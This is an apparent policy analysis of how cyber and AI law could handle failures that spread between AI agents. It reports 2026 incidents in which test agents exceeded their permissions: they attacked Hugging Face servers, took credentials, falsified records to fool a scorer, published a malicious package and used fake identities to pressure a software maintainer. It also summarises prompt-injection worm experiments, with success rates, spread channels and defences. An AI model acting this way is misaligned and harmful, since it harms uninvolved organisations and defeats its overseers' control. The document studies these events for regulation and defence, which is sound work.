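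The main weakness of this answer is that the systemic risk duties attach to models and their developers, while a cascade depends on how companies connect their agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's capability-based rules, which use computing power as a rough measure, are not appropriate for agentic systems. It also warns that responsibility is hard to assign when many parties contribute to an agent, and that authorities lack the capacity to monitor what agents do. An agent built on a small model could work in half the clinics of a region without the model's developer having any duties under Article 55.

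The Act also puts duties on companies that use AI, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, these companies must keep logs, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use when they have reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute, which would make it valuable in a cascade. But the high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring and credit decisions, and probably don't include an agent that reads freight documents.

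Legislators could amend AI law to deal with these objections. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, overlook risks from interactions among agents. It proposes examining systemic risk at four levels: a single model, several models together, a model built into a platform and a model built into an institution. The freight cascade would involve several models and end inside institutions, so this scheme would give a regulator reason to examine it. The paper also recommends broader risk assessments, closer coordination between the legal regimes and explicit attention to collective harms.

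These reforms would include sideways spread in the law's definition of risk, but developers still would not see the whole network, because they know little about which files their customers share with suppliers. Somebody would have to combine the developers' information with what users and file hosts know. In finance, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) calls the AI Act and DORA "partial legal anchors" because neither was designed for financial agents. DORA covers banks and their technology suppliers, and the AI Act covers the model, but neither was written to address traffic between different banks' agents.

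### Write a separate mandate for networks of agents

Support for a separate mandate comes mainly from research on how agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes network effects and security among seven factors that can make interacting agents dangerous. Schroeder de Witt (2025) has proposed multi-agent security as a separate research field. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests keeping groups of agents inside controlled virtual markets, with auditing and human oversight. These works explain why a network of agents needs attention as a whole, but they mostly cover research and technical design, not the powers of public bodies.

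Reed and colleagues come closer to calling for law when they write that AI autonomy "generates new systemic risks which require new solutions", but they do not hold this position either, because they direct their proposals to existing regulators.

The legal case is therefore a reconstruction, and the ESRB itself is the best precedent for it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, European supervisors concentrated on individual banks, and no EU body had the task of watching how the whole system could fail. The EU created the ESRB in 2010 to fill that gap. Agents are in a similar position today. Each company secures its own, and cyber authorities may check whether it does, but none of the three mandates singles out the connections between different companies' agents. A separate mandate could do so in three sentences, covering the protected interest, the perimeter, and then the trigger and powers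 together:

> The authority shall protect people and organisations from failures that spread between AI agents, including failures that cause small losses for each victim but large losses in total. This mandate covers anyone who operates an agent that exchanges messages, files, tools or credentials with another organisation's agents, and anyone who hosts those shared files or tools. When a failure in one organisation's agent has caused or is likely to cause failures in another's, whether or not an attacker is involved, the authority may demand records, warn those at risk and suspend a connection, tool or credential for up to 72 hours.

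In the freight example, this mandate would cover every organisation from the freight company to the hospitals. If anyone noticed the false rule, the authority could block access to the shared file before the wholesaler's agent read it again the next morning. A flaw in a model that harmed a thousand unconnected companies would not trigger the mandate, because no failure would have spread from one company to another. The draft leaves AI law to deal with this kind of common exposure.

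The draft's scope is its weakest part, because almost any company could fall within it by connecting an agent to a calendar it shares with a customer. No authority could supervise so many companies, so regulators would have to work mainly through registries, file hosts and large platforms. Legislators could also add those companies to NIS2's lists, and the practical difference between extending NIS2 and writing a new mandate would then be fairly small.

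The power to suspend connections could also do harm. An authority would often have to act before it understood the cause, and it might cut off a hospital's ordering agent when the fault lay with the wholesaler. The hospital would then need staff who could still place orders by telephone. A time limit on each suspension reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

A legislature can give a new mandate to an existing organisation, which weakens the objection that a new body would split expertise. Reed and colleagues note that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority protects the customers of financial firms and is also responsible for controlling risks to the wider system. National cyber authorities could take on responsibility for networks of AI agents in the same way, and companies would still have one place to report.

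### The new US bodies

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force, on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name refers to AI, which the president has told federal agencies to call "super intelligence". According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the task force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defence official. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others, and the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists critical infrastructure providers among the groups the task force will consult.

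The main product of the White House's AI task force will be a report, due within 120 days, on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report will also consider what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter, so the report should appear in the first half of February 2027.

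The task force does not have the kind of mandate sketched in the draft. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, though Clayton has added that the interests of the American people come first. Public accounts of its remit do not describe any companies with legal duties towards it, any type of incident that would require it to act, or any power to order anyone to disconnect an agent. It can gather information and recommend changes.

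It has nevertheless begun to ask for reports. It told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In November it discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Constantin. Reports from both developers and victims could help investigators connect the parts of a cascade that no company sees in full. But "AI-powered cyberattack" most naturally means an attack by someone using AI, so a wholesaler whose own agent had followed a false rule might not realise that the term applied to its case.

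The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommend priorities, keep investigations from interfering with each other and act as the main contact for Clayton's group. It will also develop guidance on prosecutions and advise on legislation. Prosecutors could pursue whoever planted the passage in the freight document, but they are less useful while the false rule is still spreading or when the cause is an honest mistake.

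The administration also expects AI companies to take on much of the responsibility. In an interview reported by The Straits Times, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility". Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting in early December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

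The controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". They would help against an agent that breaks out of its limits, but less against a hijacked agent, which can cause harm through access that its owner expects it to use, as the wholesaler's agent does when it opens the customer records. The accord also leaves out the companies that connect agents to one another, unless they are among the six.

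Clayton's report could recommend any of the four answers. Better reporting under existing law seems most likely, because the president has rejected calls for new regulation and the task force's review of incident reporting is to stay within existing legal frameworks.

### Where the answers part

The case for relying on existing cyber mandates depends on whether a hijacked agent counts as a cyber incident. It may not, because the agent uses access that its owner gave it and every computer may keep working. Authorities can start work without new legislation if current definitions cover hijacked agents. If the definitions exclude them, or exclude failures with no attacker, legislators would have to change the definitions before regulating more companies could help much.

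People also disagree about how far a compromise spreads. If most compromises end after one or two agents, each organisation's own security duties may be enough, and AI law can deal with flaws in shared models. A separate mandate becomes more attractive if the reproduction number between companies is above one, because even a small failure at an unsupervised company can then reach many others.

Whether to extend an existing mandate or create one with a new purpose depends on the kind of harm. Legislators can protect hospitals from a cascade that starts at a freight company by extending existing rules to cover freight companies. That approach doesn't work for harm that consists of many small losses if no authority is responsible for preventing them. Supporters of a separate mandate have to show that such losses would be large enough in total to justify the effort.

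All four answers assume that somebody could act in time. An early warning within 24 hours might be soon enough for a file that agents read once a day, but not for instructions that pass between agents in seconds. If authorities would usually be too late, the power to suspend connections would be of little use, and it would be better to limit in advance what agents can do to each other. Legislators could write such limits into NIS2 or AI law without creating a new mandate.

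## Whether a compromised agent counts as a cyber incident

An incident triggers reporting duties and most emergency powers, but each of the three mandates defines the term differently. The ESRB's 2020 report uses the definition that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote for financial authorities, which Open Risk Manual's *Cyber Incident* reproduces. The European Union's definition is in Article 6 of NIS2, and the one that governs CISA's work is in the U.S. Code. The words that decide the cases below are in bold.

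| | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|
| FSB, older version | An event that "**jeopardizes** the cyber security of an information system" or its information, or that breaches "security policies, security procedures or **acceptable use policies**", and this applies "whether resulting from malicious activity **or not**" |
| NIS2 | "an event **compromising** the availability, **authenticity, integrity** or confidentiality" of data that systems store, transmit or process, "or of the **services** offered by, or accessible via, network and information systems" |
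| U.S. Code | An occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, **without lawful authority**, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information on a system, or that jeopardises the system itself in the same way |

None of the three definitions requires an attacker. The FSB states this explicitly. Under NIS2, a company indicates in its early warning whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, but the event is an incident either way. The US definition requires a lack of authority, which can result from an honest mistake.

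The definitions differ more on whether an event must have an actual effect. The FSB and the U.S. Code include events that only create a danger, whereas NIS2 requires that the event compromised something. NIS2 calls an event that could have done so but didn't a "near miss", which companies may report voluntarily. Reporting under CIRCIA will also depend on actual effects, because the act excludes occurrences that only threaten to cause harm.

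The wording on acceptable use policies would cover the most agent failures, but it has weaker status than the rest of the definition. It comes from the version of the FSB's definition that the ESRB borrowed in 2020, which the FSB revised in 2023. A 2015 US government glossary, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Cyber Incident*, also treats breaches of such policies as incidents, but it has no legal force.

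Three of the four cases below happened in 2026, and one is hypothetical. The real cases mainly involve American and British organisations, so applying NIS2 to them tests the directive's wording, not whether anyone broke the law.

### An agent that stays within its permissions

In the freight example, the leak of customer records is an incident under NIS2 and under the FSB's definition, because it compromises confidentiality. The US definition probably covers it too, because although the wholesaler authorized its agent to open the records, nobody with authority over them decided to send them to a stranger.

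The false delivery rule is harder to classify because nobody broke into a system. The freight company's agent had permission to write in the planning file, and the wholesaler's agent had permission to change routes. Under NIS2, this is an incident if the rule compromised the integrity of the data or of the delivery service.

The compromised agent counts as a cyber incident if integrity means that information is accurate and complete, as it did in the ESRB's model. The file contains a rule that nobody at either company chose, and a planning service that sends medicines to the wrong depots is not working properly.

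The opposing argument is that the file holds exactly what an authorised user wrote in it, so its integrity is intact. If an authorised but false entry compromised integrity, so would a clerk's typing error, and cyber authorities would become responsible for clerical mistakes. NIS2's significance test weakens this objection because it filters out minor errors, and a typing error that left two hospitals without a drug might well deserve a report.

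Authenticity gives a clearer answer because it separates a hijacked agent from an ordinary mistake. The rule appears to come from the freight company but comes from a stranger, which is not true of a typing error. Authenticity would be a good starting point for a lawyer who wanted to bring prompt injection under NIS2. It would not help with the purchasing agent that closed a deal above its new spending limit, because everything in that deal was genuine.

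The FSB's older wording also covers the purchasing agent. Its owner had cut the limit, so the agent breached company policy, which counts as an incident even without an attacker. The drawback is that the answer depends on the company's written rules. The same behavior would be an incident at a careful firm with detailed rules for its agents, but might not be at a careless firm with none.

The US definition does not fit either the false rule in the freight case or the purchasing agent well. Applying it to the freight case means deciding whose authority matters, because the attacker had none but the agents that changed the data did. The purchasing agent exceeded its authority but put no information or system at risk.

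The wholesaler is the affected entity for the leaked records, and the hospitals are the affected entities for the missing drug because their service suffered. The freight company has lost nothing, but the investigators would need its records first.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work alone. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without direction from any outside attacker.

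*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most independent account. Two of the three work at METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

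Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". It links their persistence to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

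According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reported at the time that Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

The event meets all three definitions for Hugging Face, even though no person intended the attack. Outsiders read confidential data, and nobody had given OpenAI's agents lawful authority over the servers.

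OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which caused an outage of an internal service on 4 July and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. This compromised the availability of one system and the security of another, so OpenAI had incidents of its own under the FSB and NIS2 definitions. It is less clear whether the outage meets the US definition, because OpenAI had given the agents access to that service, though not the control over it that they had gained by then.

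It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report under NIS2-style rules. The duty covers incidents that significantly affect the reporting entity's own services, and OpenAI states that its products and customer data were unaffected. One could argue that its incident was significant because it damaged Hugging Face. But the obvious reporter is Hugging Face, which knew only that some agent had attacked it. Hugging Face did tell law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

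The definitions fit the start of the episode less well. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had set up a first message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. This is the nearest real counterpart to the hijacked agent that uses only its own permissions, except that there was no hijacker. NIS2's definition would probably not have covered it, because no data had leaked and no service had failed yet. The US definition probably would not have either, because OpenAI had issued the credentials. The FSB's older wording fits if OpenAI had a policy against such communication. OpenAI had meant those agents to remain isolated, but that intention may not have amounted to a policy.

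The May board was the forerunner of the one agents used to organise the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared it as a side effect of rebuilding the service in early July. On 8 July, agents that had trained while the May board existed set up the second one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers intended, as of security. A company that classifies early signs as alignment problems may never consider whether it has a cyber incident.

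Laws written for AI don't clearly do better. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

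Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some falsification. This strengthens the case for deception, although the agents were reasoning about how to fool the automated scorer, not people. The event would still have to meet the condition on catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also concludes that the event probably falls below the reporting thresholds. On this evidence, the cyber definitions cover a break-in by agents more easily than the state AI laws do.

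A government could end up in OpenAI's position. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) cites Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, who thinks a similar federal incident could begin with authorised security testing. Whether the AI agents acted "without lawful authority" would then be in dispute. Permission to test one agency's systems wouldn't extend to another agency's, but the tester could argue that the agents had authority for everything they did inside the first agency.

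### The software package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

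The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malicious code. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its infrastructure. PyPI's security systems then removed the package. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations affected across its cases, and neither had noticed anything.

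The security company had an incident under all three definitions because it lost control of its credentials and some of its systems. It chose to install the package for inspection, but that did not authorise the package's author to take credentials.

The definitions give different results for the other 14 systems. Harmful code ran on them and endangered their security, which is enough for an incident under the FSB's definition and probably under the U.S. Code's. Anthropic reports no theft from these systems, and their owners may not know they were exposed. If the code changed or disclosed nothing, these would be near misses under NIS2, and CIRCIA's stricter test might exclude them as well.

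It is unclear whether PyPI suffered an incident when it distributed the harmful package, because it stayed online and delivered the file its uploader had supplied, as it does for any other package. The FSB's older wording would cover a breach of the registry's rules on use. Under NIS2, the event would count only if a registry's service includes some assurance that packages are what they claim to be. That is a reasonable expectation, but not obviously part of the service's integrity.

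Anthropic discovered the cases, but it would hardly count as the affected entity under any of the three definitions, except perhaps through the FSB's wording on breached policies, because none of its systems failed and none of its data leaked. Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure in how it had set up the tests than to a failure of the models' alignment. NIS2's definition can cover operational failures, but the duty to report still falls on the organisation whose service suffers.

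The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, instead records both sides of the case. It lists Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, as deployers of the system, and the compromised companies as harmed. A cyber authority that did the same could link one deployer's mistake to victims that don't know of each other.

### The maintainer who refused

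The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused.

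AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It found no resulting real-world harm but reports that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

NIS2's definition is the hardest to meet in this case. The malicious code never entered the project, so the software's integrity is intact and the attempt is a near miss. The fake identities might count as compromising the authenticity of data on GitHub, which hosts the project, but then every false account on a social network would be an incident. The US definition covers "imminent" danger, and one human decision stood between the code and the project's users, so the attempt arguably qualifies, though CIRCIA's reporting duty would not apply.

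The agent's actions fit the FSB's older definition most clearly. GitHub confirmed to AISI that they broke its terms of service, and the definition doesn't specify whose policies an event has to breach. GitHub and the software project would be the affected entities. The maintainer, whom the agent deceived or tried to deceive, is a person and not an information system, so the pressure on the maintainer is not in itself an incident under any of the definitions.

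In the same test, an agent also tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned other automated AI systems might pick them up. If that had worked, a company would have had a hijacked agent with no human attacker, and its lawyers would have faced the same question as with the false delivery rule.

AISI "declared a security incident" although nobody had broken into its own systems. That was sensible, and it let staff stop all related tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. But AISI is not a regulator, and it was deciding how to respond, not interpreting a statute.

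### How broadly regulators read the definitions

A supporter of existing cyber law can reply that these doubts matter little in practice, because the definitions are broad, authorities read them broadly, and no regulator would refuse to help a hospital just because its agent had used valid permissions.

The FSB's 2023 revision of its lexicon supports this reply on the question of malice. The FSB considered limiting "cyber incident" to malicious activity, and views were mixed. It kept the broad meaning because most financial authorities already used the term that way in their policies, regulations and guidance. This is direct evidence of how financial regulators read the term, and the broad meaning would cover both the OpenAI agents and an agent that fails without an attacker.

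The rules that put these definitions into practice are narrower on whether access was permitted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies when an incident is significant under NIS2 for cloud providers, managed service providers, online marketplaces and similar companies. One trigger, as the National Law Review summarises it, is a successful, "suspectedly malicious and unauthorized access" that could cause severe operational disruption. A hijacked agent may not meet this criterion, because its access is authorised. In the attack on Hugging Face, the access was unauthorised, but it is not obvious that an agent trying to pass a test is malicious.

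The same rules have other triggers that don't depend on either word, including the theft of trade secrets, considerable damage to a person's health, and recurring incidents. The four private repositories taken from Hugging Face might count as trade secrets, and a drug shortage could damage patients' health. The triggers for trade secrets and health also cover harm that an incident could still cause, so a company that understood what its agent could affect would often find one that fits before any damage was done.

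The financial rules follow the same pattern. Under the EU standard for classifying incidents at financial firms, in the copy published by Grace GRC, malicious and unauthorised access to systems that support critical functions should always count as a major incident. If a bank's own agent followed a stranger's instructions using access the bank had given it, this rule would not apply and the bank would have to use the general criteria. DORA's definition of a cyber-attack, quoted in CIPedia's *Cyber Attack*, requires a malicious incident caused by a "threat actor", and it is doubtful that a model under test can be one.

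The financial standard treats recurring incidents with a similar apparent cause as a possible sign of a serious weakness, even if each one is minor. This idea suits agents, but the standard applies it only to repeated incidents within one firm. If the same false instruction harms fifty firms once each, no firm has a recurring incident.

Labels from other bodies don't determine how regulators would classify a compromised agent. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the breach as an AI incident, but software generated that label and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

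A sympathetic regulator could therefore treat most hijacked agents as incidents under NIS2, especially when data leaks or the attacker's instruction is mistaken for a partner's. When neither happens, a company has a reasonable argument against reporting. The Commission could remove part of this argument without a new directive, because Article 23 lets it specify when an incident is significant for any essential or important entity. It could add a criterion covering agents that act on instructions from someone with no right to give them. It could not use that power to change the definition of an incident, so whether the definition covers agents that quietly exceed their limits, as OpenAI's did in May, would still depend on how a court reads "compromising".

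## How far a compromise spreads from one agent to the next

Researchers have found that a compromise often passes through several agents in a row on isolated test networks and in simulations. The large real-world breaches that involved AI tools have spread in other ways.

### A worm among agents on a test network

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, and tested it on agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. They used the ordinary OpenClaw software on an isolated network so that the worm could not reach anyone else's agents. Earlier demonstrations used simpler systems. In 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari demonstrated an attack they called prompt infection, in which a malicious instruction passes directly between connected language models, and another group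 built a similar attack on AI email assistants.

Each trial tested whether an infected agent could infect a healthy one. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the healthy agent stored the attack in its lasting instructions, acted on it after a restart and then passed it on during an ordinary conversation. They ran 2,250 trials, 450 with each of five models, and 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

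The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when it spread through a shared skill, 55% when one agent sent it directly to another, and 51% when it came through a web page. An infected agent could approach the same target up to three times, which raised the success rate against Kimi-K2.5 from 22% on the first attempt to 40% overall.

The researchers then let the attack run along chains of agents and stopped counting at five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages. Chains through direct messages averaged only 3.0, because each agent rewrote the text and made the instruction vaguer. Because of the cap, the results don't show how far the skill chains would have gone. These tests also seem to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model, so chains among more resistant agents would probably be shorter.

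Zhang and colleagues tested defences on four of the models. With no defence, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. Adding increasingly strict written warnings to the agents' instructions lowered the success rate to 55%, then 53%, then 37%. Forbidding the agents to run unapproved commands prevented the harmful action, but 70% of agents still passed the attack on. The owner of such an agent would see no damage while the agent infected others.

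A sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to a space that is deleted afterwards, stopped the worm in all 180 trials. OpenClaw includes one, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub enabled it. People who publish their configuration may be hobbyists more often than companies, so this is weak evidence of what a hospital or a wholesaler would do.

The result does not seem to be specific to OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a platform with separate code and an additional security scanner, though again only with the most susceptible model.

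### Spread through files that people share

The agents in that experiment met in shared chat channels, but in the freight example the companies' agents never talk to each other, and the false rule travels in a planning file. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations of nearly this situation. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants cannot contact each other. One person might ask their assistant for a summary and send the file to a colleague, whose assistant then reads it.

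The researchers planted an attack in one file and gave it to one assistant. An infected assistant remembered the attacker's goal and later used an outside service run by the attacker to put the attack into new files. The researchers ran 36 simulated workflows twice per model, in settings such as healthcare and customer support, with 3 to 12 assistants in each workflow. They also ran three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start.

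| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal, 36 workflows | Runs in which the attack reached a fourth hop | Assistants reached, 30-assistant simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

In the larger simulations, each assistant infected early on passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. That number later fell below one as fewer healthy assistants remained. The outbreak grew steadily, by roughly one new infection every two time steps, because each infection had to wait until somebody asked an assistant to read an infected file.

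About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and the infections that spread from them brought the total to 22 of the run's 30. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the file again.

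The simulations favoured the attacker in several ways. Every assistant in a run used the same model, so an attack only had to work on one. The researchers had also tuned the attack to each model on practice workflows. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 development runs before an attack spread reliably. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attacks reached a second hop. They infer that better models make an attack more expensive but not impossible. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage, which supports the inference, but it is only one case.

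The attack also relied on assistants being able to send files to an unknown outside service, so companies that restrict where their agents can send data would block this method. A version that worked from memory alone lost some of its content at every hop.

Attackers may not have to design prompt injections to copy themselves. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attack-testing system had generated injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations.

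### Worms that attack machines

These attacks all depend on the company using agents. The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* could also infect a company that uses none, because their agent breaks into ordinary computers and installs copies of itself. The copies then look for further targets.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days without human direction. On average, it gained high-level access to about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Unlike WannaCry, this worm chose an attack for each machine, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It also ran its model on the computers it captured, so no AI company could have cut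 off its access to the model.

Guan and colleagues gave every machine a common weakness, so the 62% figure comes from a network that was easy to attack. They also withheld much of their method to avoid helping criminals, which makes the result harder for others to check. But they deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so a criminal's version could be harder to find.

Cheap household devices are currently a less promising target. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an October experiment in which a very large model set up a small one on eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The large model was too big to run on the devices, and none of the smaller models Anthropic tested could complete the sequence unaided. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*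 (2026), Anthropic's researchers expect such a worm to take days to copy itself and call their estimates of its spread rough. Computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran says in the same article that nobody had independently verified the work.

### From a success rate to a reproduction number

The reproduction number turns results like these into a prediction about whether an outbreak grows. In the simplest version, an infected agent reaches *k* peers and compromises each of them with probability *p*. The reproduction number *R* is then

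R = k × p

At the OpenClaw experiment's overall success rate of 0.63, a compromised agent that reaches one peer infects 0.63 agents on average, which is its reproduction number. The outbreak dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 agents, including the first. With two peers, the reproduction number is 1.26 and the outbreak can grow. With five, it is 3.15, so one compromised agent leads on average to about 3 new infections in the first round, 10 in the second and 31 in the third, as long as plenty of healthy agents remain.

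If the strongest written warning cuts the success rate to 0.37, a compromise needs three peers per agent to grow instead of two, so one extra connection per agent roughly offsets the warning's benefit.

Isolating some agents also lowers the number. Suppose owners isolate a share *s* of all agents, chosen at random. An infected agent now reaches only *k*(1 − *s*) peers that it can infect, and the outbreak shrinks if *R*(1 − *s*) is below one. The share that owners must isolate is therefore

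s > 1 − 1/R

| Peers reached | R at a 63% success rate | Share to isolate | R at a 37% success rate | Share to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | none | 0.37 | none |
| 2 | 1.26 | 21% | 0.74 | none |
| 3 | 1.89 | 47% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 5 | 3.15 | 68% | 1.85 | 46% |

The 68% in the last row is correct only if each infected agent has a single round of contacts before somebody cleans it. In all 90 trials that Zhang and colleagues ran to test whether infected agents clean themselves, the attack was still there after five restarts. Their projection assumes that owners notice and clean 5% of infected agents per round, so an infection lasts about 20 rounds. If an infected agent meets five new peers every round, it causes 3.15 × (1 − *s*) new infections per round. To stop the spread, this number must be smaller than 0.05, so owners would have to isolate about 98% of all agents. If the agent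 keeps meeting the same five peers, it can infect at most five, and isolating 80% would be enough.

Speed of detection therefore matters as much as the success of each attack. Ros similarly listed late discovery among the things that make a cyber incident worse. If the wholesaler finds the false rule on the first morning, its agent has had one round of contacts, but if it takes a month, the agent has had thirty.

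A single average can also mislead when agents belong to different groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with two classes of agent. Within each class the reproduction number is below one, so an outbreak confined to that class would die out. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the number for the whole system to 1.092. Isolation and controls on what agents store reduce it to 0.381.

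In a hypothetical outbreak, each compromised hospital agent infects an average of 0.6 other hospital agents and 0.5 supplier agents, and each compromised supplier agent infects 0.6 other supplier agents and 0.5 hospital agents. Each compromised agent therefore infects 1.1 others on average, and the outbreak grows. A health authority that counted only infections passed between hospitals would measure 0.6 infections per agent and expect the outbreak to die out.

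### Why a laboratory rate is not a transmission rate

The 63% is the chance that an attack works once an infected agent is interacting with a healthy one, given up to three attempts of eight exchanges each. Outside the laboratory, the two agents first have to come into contact. In the file-sharing simulations, 69% to 100% of assistants that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that healthy assistants read were infected.

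Real channels are also busier. Other messages compete for the agent's attention, people may notice an odd request, and some owners change the default settings. Zhang and colleagues expect these factors to slow the spread and make each hop less likely to succeed. If only half of the five peers read the malicious message, and people stop half of the remaining attempts, the reproduction number would fall from 3.15 to about 0.8, below the level of 1 needed for the compromise to keep spreading.

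Other differences make the real number higher. The 63% averages over strong and weak versions of the attack, and a competent attacker would not use the weak ones. Shared skills alone would give a reproduction number of 4.1 with five peers. Attackers can also keep improving a method after a defence appears, whereas the researchers tested their defences against a fixed set of attacks.

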